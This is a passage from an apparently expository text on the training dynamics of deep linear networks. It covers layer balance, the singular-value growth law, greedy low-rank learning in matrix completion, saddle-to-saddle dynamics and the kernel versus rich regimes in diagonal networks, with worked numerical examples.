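W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt) = (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ.

Adding each side to its own transpose gives the rate of change of W₂ᵀW₂ on the left and of W₁W₁ᵀ on the right. These rates are equal, so W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant throughout training.

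Both products are Gram matrices. W₂ᵀW₂ contains the inner products between the columns of W₂, and W₁W₁ᵀ contains those between the rows of W₁. The diagonal entries of their difference compare the squared length of the weights leaving each hidden unit with that of the weights entering it. If the whole difference is zero at the start, the layers are balanced and stay balanced. The same calculation works for every neighbouring pair of layers in a deeper network. Because G cancels, the result holds for any data and any differentiable loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that it holds for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinear function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

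Small random layers are not exactly balanced, but their imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Suppose two single weights start at 0.01 and 0.02 and their product has to reach 1. The difference between their squares stays at 0.0003 throughout training. One weight starts at twice the other, but they end at about 0.99993 and 1.00008. Cohen and Razin use this reasoning to justify treating the layers as exactly balanced. The reasoning is weakest at the start of training, when the imbalance can be as large as the Gram matrices.

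### One equation for the product matrix

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as USVᵀ. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, and the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, called singular vectors. Suppose the layers are square and W₁ = USVᵀ. Then W₁W₁ᵀ = US²Uᵀ, and balance makes W₂ᵀW₂ the same matrix. The second layer must therefore have the form W₂ = QSUᵀ, where the columns of Q are again perpendicular unit vectors. In the product, UᵀU cancels:

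W = W₂W₁ = QS²Vᵀ.

With N balanced layers, all the layers have the same singular values, and the singular values of W are the N-th powers of these.

The product rule gives dW/dt = −W₂W₂ᵀG − GW₁ᵀW₁. By the decompositions above, W₂W₂ᵀ = QS²Qᵀ, which is the square root of WWᵀ, and W₁ᵀW₁ is likewise the square root of WᵀW. So the layers drop out:

dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½ G − G(WᵀW)^½.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived the equation for any depth N:

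dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) G (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N), for j from 1 to N.

With one layer both powers are zero, which leaves ordinary gradient flow, dW/dt = −G.

Suppose that, at depth 2, W has singular values 1 and 0.01. The extra factors in the equation multiply the part of the gradient within the strong direction by 1 + 1 = 2, the part within the weak direction by 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the parts that mix the two by 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. When training starts near zero, W is almost entirely the sum of its changes so far, so these factors favour directions in which training has already moved. Cohen and Razin compare this effect to momentum.

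The 2018 paper also proved that no penalty added to the loss can reproduce this effect. If the right-hand side of the equation were the gradient of some function, its integral around every closed loop would be zero, but the proof shows that the integral is nonzero for some loops. This result concerns the path of training, so the end point may still minimise some function, as it does when the measurements commute.

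### The growth law

Let s be one singular value of W, with unit singular vectors u and v, so that s = uᵀWv. Unit vectors can change only at right angles to themselves, and such changes do not affect s to first order. Therefore ds/dt = uᵀ(dW/dt)v. In the j-th term of the equation for W, the factor on the left contributes s^(2(j−1)/N) and the factor on the right contributes s^(2(N−j)/N). These exponents add up to 2 − 2/N in each of the N terms, which gives

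ds/dt = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · p, where p = −uᵀGv.

The number p is the rate at which this singular value, s, would change in a single-layer model at the same W. It is negative when a smaller s would lower the loss.

A network of N layers with one weight each, all equal to w, gives the exponent 2 − 2/N. Here s = wᴺ. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other N − 1 weights, and so does the effect of that weight on s. Each layer therefore adds a term proportional to w^(2N−2), which equals s^(2−2/N), to the growth rate of s.

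The table compares a singular value of 1 with one of 0.01 when both receive the same push.

| Depth | Power of s | Speed at 1 divided by speed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 |
| Very large | Almost 2 | Almost 10,000 |

The same law makes small singular values shrink slowly. At depth 2, s is its starting value times the exponential of the integral of 2p over time, which is never zero. At greater depth, s^(−(N−2)/N) changes at the finite rate −(N−2)p, so it cannot become infinite in finite time, and s cannot reach zero. This is why the determinant in Razin and Cohen's counterexample cannot change sign. After a full-rank start, the matrix can therefore become only approximately low-rank, with some singular values very small but not zero.

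The law alone does not imply that the largest singular value grows fastest. At depth 2, a singular value of 0.01 grows as fast as a singular value of 1 if its push is 100 times as strong. Every singular value at depth 2 grows at the rate 2p in proportion to its size, so the ratio between two of them changes only if their pushes differ. At depth 3, the proportional rate is 3s^(1/3)p, which increases with s, so the ratio of a larger singular value to a smaller one grows even when their pushes are equal.

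### Two singular values and two starting points

Suppose all the entries of a 2×2 target are known, and the target is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, and a two-layer network starts with W = aI, where each layer is √a times the identity. The singular vectors then never move, and a singular value with target m receives the push m − s. The growth law becomes ds/dt = 2s(m − s), whose solution is

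s(t) = a·m / (a + (m − a)·exp(−2mt)).

| Time | Values from a = 0.000001 | Values from a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 and 0.000001 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00005 and 0.000007 | 1.90 and 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.15 and 0.0004 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.99 and 0.02 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.00 and 0.55 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 |

At t = 5, the run from the small start has almost finished learning the first singular value and has barely begun learning the second. Its entropy-based effective rank is about 1.06. The run from 0.5 has no such stage. Its larger singular value is never more than 2.15 times the smaller one, and its effective rank never falls below 1.87, compared with 1.89 for the target.

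Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found this S-shaped solution before the general growth law was known. They studied regression with whitened inputs, which are rescaled so that their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each target value m is then the strength of a correlation between an input pattern and an output pattern. They showed that the time needed to learn a correlation is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also obtained the power 2 − 2/N for deeper networks whose layers start aligned with these patterns. In 2019, Arora and colleagues proved the law for a wide class of losses and for singular vectors that rotate during training.

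Starting closer to zero delays the rise of each singular value but doesn't slow it. From a = 10⁻⁶, the two values reach half their targets at about t = 3.6 and t = 6.9. From a = 10⁻¹², they do so at about t = 7.1 and t = 13.8. In both cases, the first value takes about 1.1 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its target, and the second takes about 2.2. A smaller start therefore lengthens the period when only one singular value is large.

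With three layers and W again starting at 10⁻⁶ times the identity, the first and second singular values reach their halfway points near t = 50 and t = 99. When the first value is halfway, the second has grown only about eightfold, compared with about 1,400-fold at the same stage with two layers. The separation is sharper at depth 3, but training takes longer. Dividing the starting value by 1,000 makes the time to reach halfway ten times as long at depth 3, but adds only a fixed amount at depth 2.

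Both runs in the table end at the same matrix because the data determine every entry, so the low-rank stage affects the result only if training stops early. When the data do not fully determine the matrix, the low-rank stage can also affect the final matrix.

### When the data leave the answer open

In the earlier example of a diagonal matrix with entries w₁ and w₂ and the single measurement 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the push on w₁ is twice the push on w₂, whatever the error. Arora and colleagues used the growth law to solve single-measurement problems of this kind for every depth, assuming that the singular vectors have stopped moving. Dividing the law for w₂ by the law for w₁ eliminates time and the error, leaving a direct relation between the two values.

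In a single-layer model, w₂ grows half as much as w₁. At depth 2, w₂ grows in proportion to the square root of w₁. From depth 3 onwards, w₂ has a ceiling of 2^(N/(N−2)) times its starting value, however large w₁ becomes. At depth 3 that is eight times its starting value. The following solutions all fit the measurement and come from the start W = 0.0001·I:

| Depth | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
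| 2 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.0004 |

As the starting value shrinks to zero, the solution at every depth from 2 upwards approaches (1, 0), as the theorems for commuting measurements predict. For any particular starting value, however, the solution depends on the depth. The remaining w₂ shrinks in proportion to the square root of the starting value at depth 2, and to the starting value itself at depth 3. This may explain why smaller initial weights affected only the depth-2 networks in the 2019 matrix completion experiments. The deeper networks were probably already close to their limit.

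### Singular values in larger runs

Arora and colleagues also tracked the leading singular values during training on two matrix completion problems. One was a random 100×100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,000 observed entries, and the other used 10,000 of the MovieLens 100k ratings. They compared depths 1, 2 and 3, with hidden layers wide enough not to limit the rank.

With two or three layers, the singular values stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly. This change was sharper with three layers, and the deeper model ended with lower effective rank. The same pattern appeared on the film ratings, which were not generated from a known low-rank matrix. These plots support the direction of the effect but do not test the exact exponent, because the pushes also changed during training.

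Saxe and colleagues tested their formula more closely and quantitatively in a setting where it predicts the whole learning curve. They trained a network with 32 hidden units on 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching, tree-like process. The layers started from small random weights, so they were neither exactly balanced nor aligned with the data. The learning curves still roughly followed the formula, with some delay, which Saxe and colleagues attribute partly to competition between patterns that were not yet separated.

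### The premises behind the mechanism

The growth law depends on balance and very small steps. The claim that training builds up rank gradually, starting with the strongest directions, depends on two further assumptions.

| Premise | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| Balanced layers | The equation for W no longer contains the separate layers |
| Very small steps | Balance lasts, and the differential equation describes training |
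| Small start | The waits are long enough to separate the singular values |
| Aligned singular vectors | Each singular value follows its own equation |

The first premise excludes unbalanced starts, which can lead to different solutions. The run from a = 0.5 showed what happens without the third.

Alignment held by construction in both worked examples. In general, the singular vectors of W rotate during training, which changes the gradient's effect on each singular value. When some entries are missing, G also depends on which errors remain, so one cannot predict the order of learning from the hidden matrix. Arora and colleagues proved that if the singular values are distinct and non-zero and the singular vectors have stopped moving, those vectors must be aligned with the singular vectors of G, but the theorem does not guarantee that they stop. In the depth-2 runs above, the singular vectors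 stayed approximately aligned with the gradient for as long as W was changing.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, relaxed the requirement of whitened inputs for two-layer regression. Their theorem requires only that the correlations among the inputs have approximately the same directions as the correlations between inputs and outputs. As the initial weights shrink to zero, with time rescaled to compensate for the longer wait, each component jumps from zero to its final value at time 1/σ, where σ is its input–output correlation. These separate jumps suggest that training passes a sequence of saddle points. A single-layer model instead learns the components together.

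The initial weights still have to be aligned with the data. The theorem allows only a small mismatch in their directions, because the bound on the resulting error grows with training time t like exp(ct²) for some constant c. Smaller initial weights take longer to grow, so the theorem applies only if the mismatch shrinks much faster than the initial weights do.

### Finite steps

Ordinary gradient descent does not conserve balance exactly. For two layers and step size η, one step adds

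η²(W₁GᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀGGᵀW₂)

to the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow. Du and colleagues used this for fully observed low-rank matrices, with step sizes that decrease slightly faster than 1/√t, where t now counts steps. The squares of such steps have a finite sum, which keeps the accumulated imbalance small. The steps themselves have an infinite sum if they do not decrease faster than 1/t, so training can still travel as far as it needs to. Du and colleagues proved that it then converges to a global minimum.

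Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, analysed constant steps. Their target is symmetric and fully observed, and every layer starts at αI. The step size must satisfy

η < 1 / ((3N − 2)·M^(2N−2)),

where M is the larger of α and the N-th root of the target's largest singular value. For two layers and a largest eigenvalue of 10, this allows any step below 0.025. Chou and colleagues then bound the number of steps each eigenvalue needs to reach a given accuracy. Clearly larger eigenvalues need fewer steps, and greater depth makes the differences more pronounced.

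In an experiment illustrating this result, a two-layer network was trained with α = 0.01 and η = 0.01 on a 200×200 target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and the rest zero. Effective rank here is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, not the entropy-based measure. It starts at 200, falls to about 1, then climbs through plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best rank-2 and rank-3 approximations. Under the gradient flow formula, the three eigenvalues reach half their final values at roughly 60, 110 and 460 steps. Stopping between the last two of these times would give a matrix close to the best rank-2 approximation.

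Negative eigenvalues are an exception to the rule that full data determine the end point. If all the layers start at the same positive multiple of the identity, gradient descent recovers the positive eigenvalues but replaces the negative ones with zero. For example, a target with eigenvalues 2 and −1 leads to a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0, which does not fit the data. Chou and colleagues proved that gradient descent recovers the whole target if one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity, which breaks the exact balance. They regard the failure as a special case that would hardly ever occur in practice, and rounding errors can be enough to prevent it.

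### Noisy targets

Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied when the low-rank plateaus exist and whether they persist when the target contains errors. For two layers, their sufficient conditions are large enough gaps between eigenvalues, a small enough initialisation and small enough steps. With eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and α = 0.01, all three plateaus were visible at a step size of 0.005, but none were visible at 0.1.

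However, the larger step size, η = 0.1, puts training on the edge of instability. Near the target eigenvalue of 10, each step multiplies the remaining error in each layer by about 1 − 20η, which is −1 at this step size. The comparison therefore does not show how moderately larger steps affect the plateaus.

For the noisy case, Wang and Chou added a symmetric random matrix E to the target, which moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, the largest singular value of E. They proved that during the plateau for rank L, the effective rank stays close to that of the best rank-L approximation of the clean target. The noise adds at most 2L‖E‖/λ₁ to the error, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the clean target. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, setting L = 2 and ‖E‖ = 0.5 gives a noise term of 0.2. The second and third plateaus differ by only 0.1 in effective rank, so the bound is too loose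 to separate them.

In the experiments, more noise made gradient descent leave the rank-2 plateau earlier, which leaves less time to stop at a good approximation. If training continues, gradient descent also fits the positive eigenvalues that come from the noise, because it converges to the positive part of any target.

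## Learning one rank at a time

When every entry of the target is known, training from small initial weights pauses near the best rank-one approximation, then near the best rank-two approximation, and so on. Li and colleagues argue that two-layer networks train in much the same way when entries are missing. They describe training in the limit of vanishing initial weights as an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which starts with a rank-one fit and raises the rank only when it cannot improve the fit further. This is the most specific positive account of implicit regularisation in these networks, because it predicts a particular matrix and not just a tendency towards low rank.

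### The algorithm

Take the symmetric model W = UUᵀ with a convex loss, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. If v is a unit vector, adding a small multiple ε of vvᵀ to W changes the loss by about ε·vᵀGv. The loss therefore falls fastest when v is the top eigenvector of −G. Greedy Low-Rank Learning uses this fact as follows:

1. Begin with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of −G. If it is not positive, stop and return W.
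3. Otherwise, append the column √ε·v to U, where v is the matching eigenvector and ε is tiny.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until the gradient vanishes, then return to step 2.

After r rounds, U has r columns, so W has rank at most r. The stopping rule is correct because the loss is convex, so no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss if −G has no positive eigenvalue when gradient descent halts.

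Each stopping point before the last is a saddle point of the full network. Gradient flow moves the factor U by dU/dt = −GU, so a column of zeros stays at zero. Adding such columns to U at a stopping point therefore gives a point where the whole gradient is zero, but moving one of them slightly along v lowers the loss.

The older columns continue to change after each new one appears. Rank-One Matrix Pursuit, an earlier greedy method, instead fixes each direction once chosen and refits only the coefficients.

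### Why the top direction wins

Close to the origin, the factor follows the linear equation from the 4×4 counterexample, dU/dt = MU, where M is −G at W = 0. If M has eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … and unit eigenvectors u₁, u₂, and so on, the solution is

U(t) = Σ exp(μᵢt) uᵢuᵢᵀ U(0).

This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix. The part of U along u₁ outgrows the part along u₂ by a factor of exp((μ₁ − μ₂)t), so U becomes nearly rank one.

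The approximation fails once W is large enough to change G, so the proof needs a moment when u₁ already dominates but W is still small. A smaller initialisation leaves more time before W becomes large, and Li and colleagues show that such a moment exists whenever the initialisation is small enough. From then on, the run is close to one that began exactly along u₁, so different random initialisations follow almost the same path.

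The theorem for the first stage has three conditions:

- The start W(0) shrinks to zero.
- The top eigenvalue μ₁ is positive and strictly larger than μ₂.
- The overlap u₁ᵀW(0)u₁ remains at least a fixed fraction of the size of W(0) as the start shrinks.

Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to the first-stage path of the algorithm, after shifting time to account for the longer wait. At any fixed shifted time, the error is at most a constant times ‖W(0)‖^(γ/(2μ₁ + γ)), where γ = μ₁ − μ₂.

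Showing where gradient flow ends requires further assumptions. If the loss is analytic, as squared loss is, and the rank-one path stays bounded, then the path converges to a limit. If that limit also minimises the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to it too. When the data can be fitted exactly, the limit meets this second condition only if it fits the data exactly.

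### The missing entry is 4

These conditions settle the case of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). For an ordinary two-layer network W = W₂W₁, stacking W₂ on top of W₁ᵀ gives one factor U with four rows. W is the top-right block of UUᵀ, and the problem becomes the earlier 4×4 counterexample with R = 2.

With a zero in the missing position, the observed part has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), and its singular values are about 2.56 and 1.56. The eigenvalues of M for the stacked factor are these two numbers and their negatives, so the largest eigenvalue is positive and exceeds the second largest by exactly 1. Random weights have a nonzero overlap with the top eigenvector with probability one.

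Overlap can fail for special initialisations. If W₁ = −W₂ᵀ, the product is −W₂W₂ᵀ, and gradient flow preserves this relation on this problem. The product's diagonal entries can't be positive, so its top-left entry never reaches the target value of 1.

In the rank-one stage, the two layers follow the same vector (x, y), and W has rows (x², xy) and (xy, y²). The loss is the one from the counterexample with R = 2:

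½(x² − 1)² + (xy − 2)².

The path leaves the origin along (0.79, 0.62), the top singular vector of the observed part.

The loss starts at 4.5 and can only fall, which keeps x² below 4 and xy below about 4.12. The difference y² − x² changes at the rate 2x²(x² − 1), so it grows only while |x| > 1, when |y| is below about 4.12. Both x and y therefore stay bounded, and as in the counterexample, the path must end at (1, 2) or (−1, −2). Both points give the same rank-one matrix, which fits all three known entries and has y² = 4 as its missing entry.

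Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation therefore predicts 4 for the missing entry. Minimising the nuclear norm would give 1, and training the entries directly from zero would give 0. During training, the vector had to turn from (0.79, 0.62) to the direction of (1, 2). Rank-One Matrix Pursuit would keep the original direction, and its best rank-one matrix, with rows (1.86, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.13), does not fit the observed entries.

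The sign of the initial determinant affects how close a run comes to 4. In any exact fit, the missing entry equals 4 plus the determinant, and the determinant keeps its sign during training if the layers are balanced. From W(0) = αI, the second direction shrinks during the initial plateau, before the first has grown. Applying the growth law along the rank-one path gives a final entry of about 4 + 0.1·α^1.6, which is within 0.0001 of 4 at α = 0.01.

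If the start's second direction, measured along the singular vectors of the observed part, has the opposite sign, the determinant is negative and the second direction grows. By the same rough calculation, the missing entry is still about 0.25 short of 4 at α = 10⁻⁸, and comes within 0.01 only at around α = 10⁻¹². Both starts have the same limit, but with the second it would be visible only at an extremely small α.

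The theorem does not cover Razin and Cohen's matrix, which has 1s in two opposite corners and a 0 in a third. The two singular values of its observed part are equal, so there is no gap between them, and no finite rank-one matrix fits the data.

### Later stages

If the rank-one stage does not fit the data, training has to leave the saddle. Li and colleagues show that for a convex loss and a full-size U, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, where the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient flow from a random start converges to a strict saddle with probability zero.

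They also prove that it leaves along the top eigenvector of −G at the saddle, as the algorithm does, if the saddle is a local minimum among matrices of its own rank, the top eigenvalue is unique, and the run arrives with some overlap with the top eigenvector. A random start provides this overlap at the origin, but at later saddles the direction of arrival depends on the earlier training. The overlap cannot be negative, because W is positive semidefinite, but it could become negligible compared with the remaining distance to the saddle. Li and colleagues expect this not to happen "generically", meaning outside exceptional cases, but do not prove it.

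Complete proofs exist for problems in which the whole target is known. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) shows that gradient flow from a general small start passes near the best rank-k approximation for each k in turn. The start must be small enough for

(log(1/α) + log c) / (log(1/α) + log C) > σₖ₊₁/σₖ

to hold for every k, where c and C are constants that depend on the required accuracy. As a ratio r of neighbouring singular values approaches 1, the required log(1/α) grows roughly like 1/(1 − r). Going from a ratio of 0.5 to one of 0.9 therefore calls for about five times as many zeros after the decimal point.

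*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) also proves the full sequence of saddles for two layers with small random initial weights. For matrix completion, where the residual errors keep changing which direction is learned next, results about the later stages still depend on the unproved conditions.

### What depth adds

Less has been proved for three or more layers. Li and colleagues prove that training follows a deep version of the algorithm when W starts at αI, but only during the first stage. They also assume that no eigenvalue of M is larger in absolute value than μ₁.

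Depth helps by leaving less of the solution outside the leading direction. If the rank-one stage fits the data, the part of the solution beyond rank one is roughly α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁) with two layers. With three or more layers, it is at most a constant times α, under a further regularity condition. The difference is large when μ₁ and μ₂ are close. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments they were 6.23 and 5.41, which makes the exponent for two layers only 0.13. Ignoring constants, starting from α = 10⁻³ then leaves about 0.4 with two layers and 0.001 with three. Reaching 0.001 with two layers would require α to be around 10⁻²³.

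This follows from the growth law because, at depth 3 or more, the leading direction can reach full size while the others have grown only by a constant factor.

The drawback of a smaller α is a longer wait at the origin. For N ≥ 3 layers, the wait is proportional to α^(−(1 − 2/N)), so at depth 4, dividing α by 1,000 makes it about 32 times as long.

### The 20×20 experiment

The eigenvalues 6.23 and 5.41 come from a test on a hidden random symmetric 20×20 matrix of rank 3, whose nonzero eigenvalues were 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. Each symmetric pair of entries was visible with probability 0.3. That gives an average of 63 independent observations, only slightly more than the 57 numbers needed to specify a symmetric rank-3 matrix of this size.

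Greedy Low-Rank Learning recovered the hidden matrix in three stages. Li and colleagues then trained a full-size two-layer model from 20 random starts at each of several initialisation scales, and measured the distance between its path and the algorithm's. The distance shrank towards zero as the initialisation scale did. This is better evidence than a low-rank final answer would be, because it compares the whole path with a prediction that involves no random start.

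Gradient descent passed the same saddles at every depth tested, but came much closer to them with three or more layers. Deeper models also reached solutions close to rank 3 from starting norms of about 10⁻³, whereas two-layer models needed far smaller norms. Going beyond three layers made little difference. The runs with three or four layers used adaptive step sizes, because gradient flow would otherwise have spent most of its time near saddles.

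Gradient descent did better than nuclear norm minimisation in the earlier test, where about a quarter of the entries were observed. Greedy Low-Rank Learning also recovered the hidden matrix in that test, but Rank-One Matrix Pursuit had difficulty.

### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes the same process through the weights instead of the product matrix. A network with one unit in each hidden layer can only represent matrices of rank one. Adding hidden units with zero weights widens the network without changing the function it computes, and gradient flow leaves the added units at zero. Every training path of the narrow network is therefore also a path of the wide one. Rotating the hidden layers gives further copies of each path.

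Their theorem concerns random Gaussian weights whose scale goes to zero. If the gradient at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value, the path leaving the origin converges to one of these embedded one-unit paths. This holds for any twice-differentiable convex loss that the zero matrix does not already minimise. The probability is one for two or three layers, but for deeper networks the theorem guarantees only a probability of at least ½, because the proof does not rule out training getting stuck near the origin.

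Unlike Li and colleagues' result for deep networks, the theorem does not require a balanced initialisation. The limiting path is still balanced because it starts at the origin, where all layers are zero.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that training then follows a path of a two-unit network, then of a three-unit one, and so on until the network fits the data. In their example, a four-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer completed a 10×10 matrix of rank 3. The training loss had three plateaus, matching the three saddles on the predicted path.

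There are two obstacles to a proof. First, training might reach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction, a problem Li and colleagues also met. Second, the later saddles of a deep network differ from the origin, where the first N − 1 derivatives of the loss all vanish. At the rank-one saddle, the loss curves upwards in some directions and is flat to several orders in others. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) still describe proving results for the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

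### A complete path for diagonal networks

In a diagonal linear network, the output is Σ kᵢxᵢ, and each coefficient kᵢ is the product of its own chain of weights. Because there are no singular vectors to rotate, the later saddles are tractable. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) gave the whole sequence of saddles for two layers. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to deeper networks with general starting directions and to a wider class of two-layer networks.

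Each coefficient stays close to zero until a running total reaches a threshold, which is 1 for every coefficient in the standard two-layer network. The total grows at a rate equal to the correlation between the coefficient's feature and the current errors. When one total reaches its threshold, the network quickly refits all the active coefficients, during which none of them can change sign. This changes the errors, so the remaining totals then grow at new rates.

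Consider three features and two equations:

k₁ + 0.44k₃ = 1.1

k₂ + 0.4k₃ = 1.

The third feature alone can fit both, with k₃ = 2.5. But the initial speeds are 1.1, 1 and 0.884, so the first feature is learned first and takes the value 1.1. The speeds of the second and third then become 1 and 0.4, so the second is learned next, and training ends at (1.1, 1, 0). This solution uses two features although one would be enough, but the sum of its absolute values is 2.1 instead of 2.5.

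Zhao and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional ties, the process always ends at a fit that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each multiplied by its distance. With three or more layers, these distances depend on the relative sizes of the initial weights. In the example, reducing the third feature's distance to 0.82 changes the endpoint of training to (0, 0, 2.5). The first feature still enters the fit first, but the third now enters second, and refitting then returns the first coefficient to zero.

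The number of active features therefore need not rise by one at each saddle. Extending this complete proof to full matrices remains open.

### Greedy growth and the lowest rank

For matrices too, adding rank only when training gets stuck does not guarantee the lowest possible rank. Bai and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9), where ? marks an unobserved entry. Infinitely many rank-one matrices fit the observed entries, including vvᵀ with v = (1, √5, 3), but training from a small initialisation ends at rank 2.

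The known entries form two groups, the four corners and the centre, which share no row or column. The corners have the larger singular value, 10 against 5, so training fits them first and pauses near the saddle vvᵀ with v = (1, 0, 3). It then fits the centre entry, 5, separately. The weights for the corners lie along one direction in the hidden layer, and those for the centre along another, which the random start determines. The product has rank one only if the two directions coincide. If the angle between them is θ, the missing entry in the first row is √5·cos θ, which varies from run to run.

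Greedy Low-Rank Learning also returns a rank-2 matrix here, but it always fills the missing entries with zeros. The algorithm and training therefore produce different matrices, and neither matrix has the lowest possible rank. The saddle is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices, since changing the 0 in v lowers the loss without raising the rank. Li and colleagues' theorem about later stages therefore does not apply. The exception comes from which entries are observed, so choosing their values at random would not remove it.

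The evidence is more favourable when the known entries form a single connected group, as in the 2×2 example. Bai and colleagues tested every sampling pattern for 3×3 matrices and found that training reached the lowest rank in the connected cases. They also trained on a connected 4×4 matrix with one missing entry, whose rank is 3 only if that entry is 1.2. With very small initial weights, the model passed close to the best approximation of each rank in turn and ended at rank 3. With larger initial weights, it nearly always ended at rank 4.

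Their theorem guarantees the lowest rank only if training reaches the best possible fit at every rank, and they have not proved that connected data ensure this. A stage could stop at a local minimum even though another matrix of the same rank fits the data, and the algorithm would then raise the rank too early. Jacot and colleagues describe the process as a greedy algorithm that finds the lowest-rank solution, which assumes that this does not happen. Finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally intractable in general, so no fast procedure is likely to avoid such mistakes on every problem.

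## How the starting weights and the observed data change the result

The greedy account of training applies in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. Diagonal networks trained with squared error have an exact formula for initial weights of any size, so they show most clearly what changes when the weights start further from zero.

### An exact answer for diagonal networks

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a two-layer diagonal network in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every weight starts at the same value α, so the coefficients start at zero for any α. Unless α is zero, this starting point is not a saddle point.

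Under gradient flow, uᵢ grows or shrinks exponentially and vᵢ does the opposite. If sᵢ is the running total of the push on coefficient i, then

xᵢ = α²(exp(sᵢ) − exp(−sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(sᵢ).

As in linear regression, the vector s is always a combination of the input vectors. Solving for s gives sᵢ = arcsinh(xᵢ/2α²), which is the derivative with respect to xᵢ of

Q(x) = α² Σ q(xᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

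Q is convex, so an exact fit has the smallest Q of all exact fits if the gradient of Q there is a linear combination of the inputs. If training converges to an exact fit, it therefore converges to one that minimises Q among exact fits. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α makes Q behave like the squared Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α goes to zero, Q becomes proportional to the sum of absolute values.

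In the earlier example x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, the input is (1, 2), so s = (ν, 2ν) for some number ν, and x₂/x₁ = 2cosh(ν). When the starting weights are large, a tiny ν is enough to satisfy the equation, and the ratio stays near 2. When they are small, ν has to be large, which makes x₂ much larger than x₁.

| α | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
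| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 2.49 |

The limits are (1, 2), the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, and (0, 2.5), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. The model, the data and the initial function are the same in every row.

In linear regression, training finds the exact fit whose weights are closest to the initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that in the deep linear models they study, training minimises a different function, which agrees with this distance in the limits of very small and very large initial weights but differs from it in between.

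### Lazy and rich training

At α = 10, fitting x₂ = 2 changes the two weights only slightly, from 10 to 10.05 and 9.95. Over this short distance, the network is almost identical to its linear approximation around the start, xᵢ ≈ 2α(change in uᵢ − change in vᵢ). Training that approximation is ordinary linear regression, which is why the Euclidean norm appears. This is called the lazy or kernel regime. At α = 0.01, u₂ has to grow from 0.01 to about 1.58, and the linear approximation fails completely. This is called the rich regime.

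The difference matters when few features are relevant. If r of d coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are random, the rich limit needs on the order of r·log d examples to predict well, while the lazy limit needs on the order of d. But a smaller α slows training, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still predicts well. In their simulations, this α became extremely small as the number of examples approached the minimum needed, but a few more examples allowed a much larger α.

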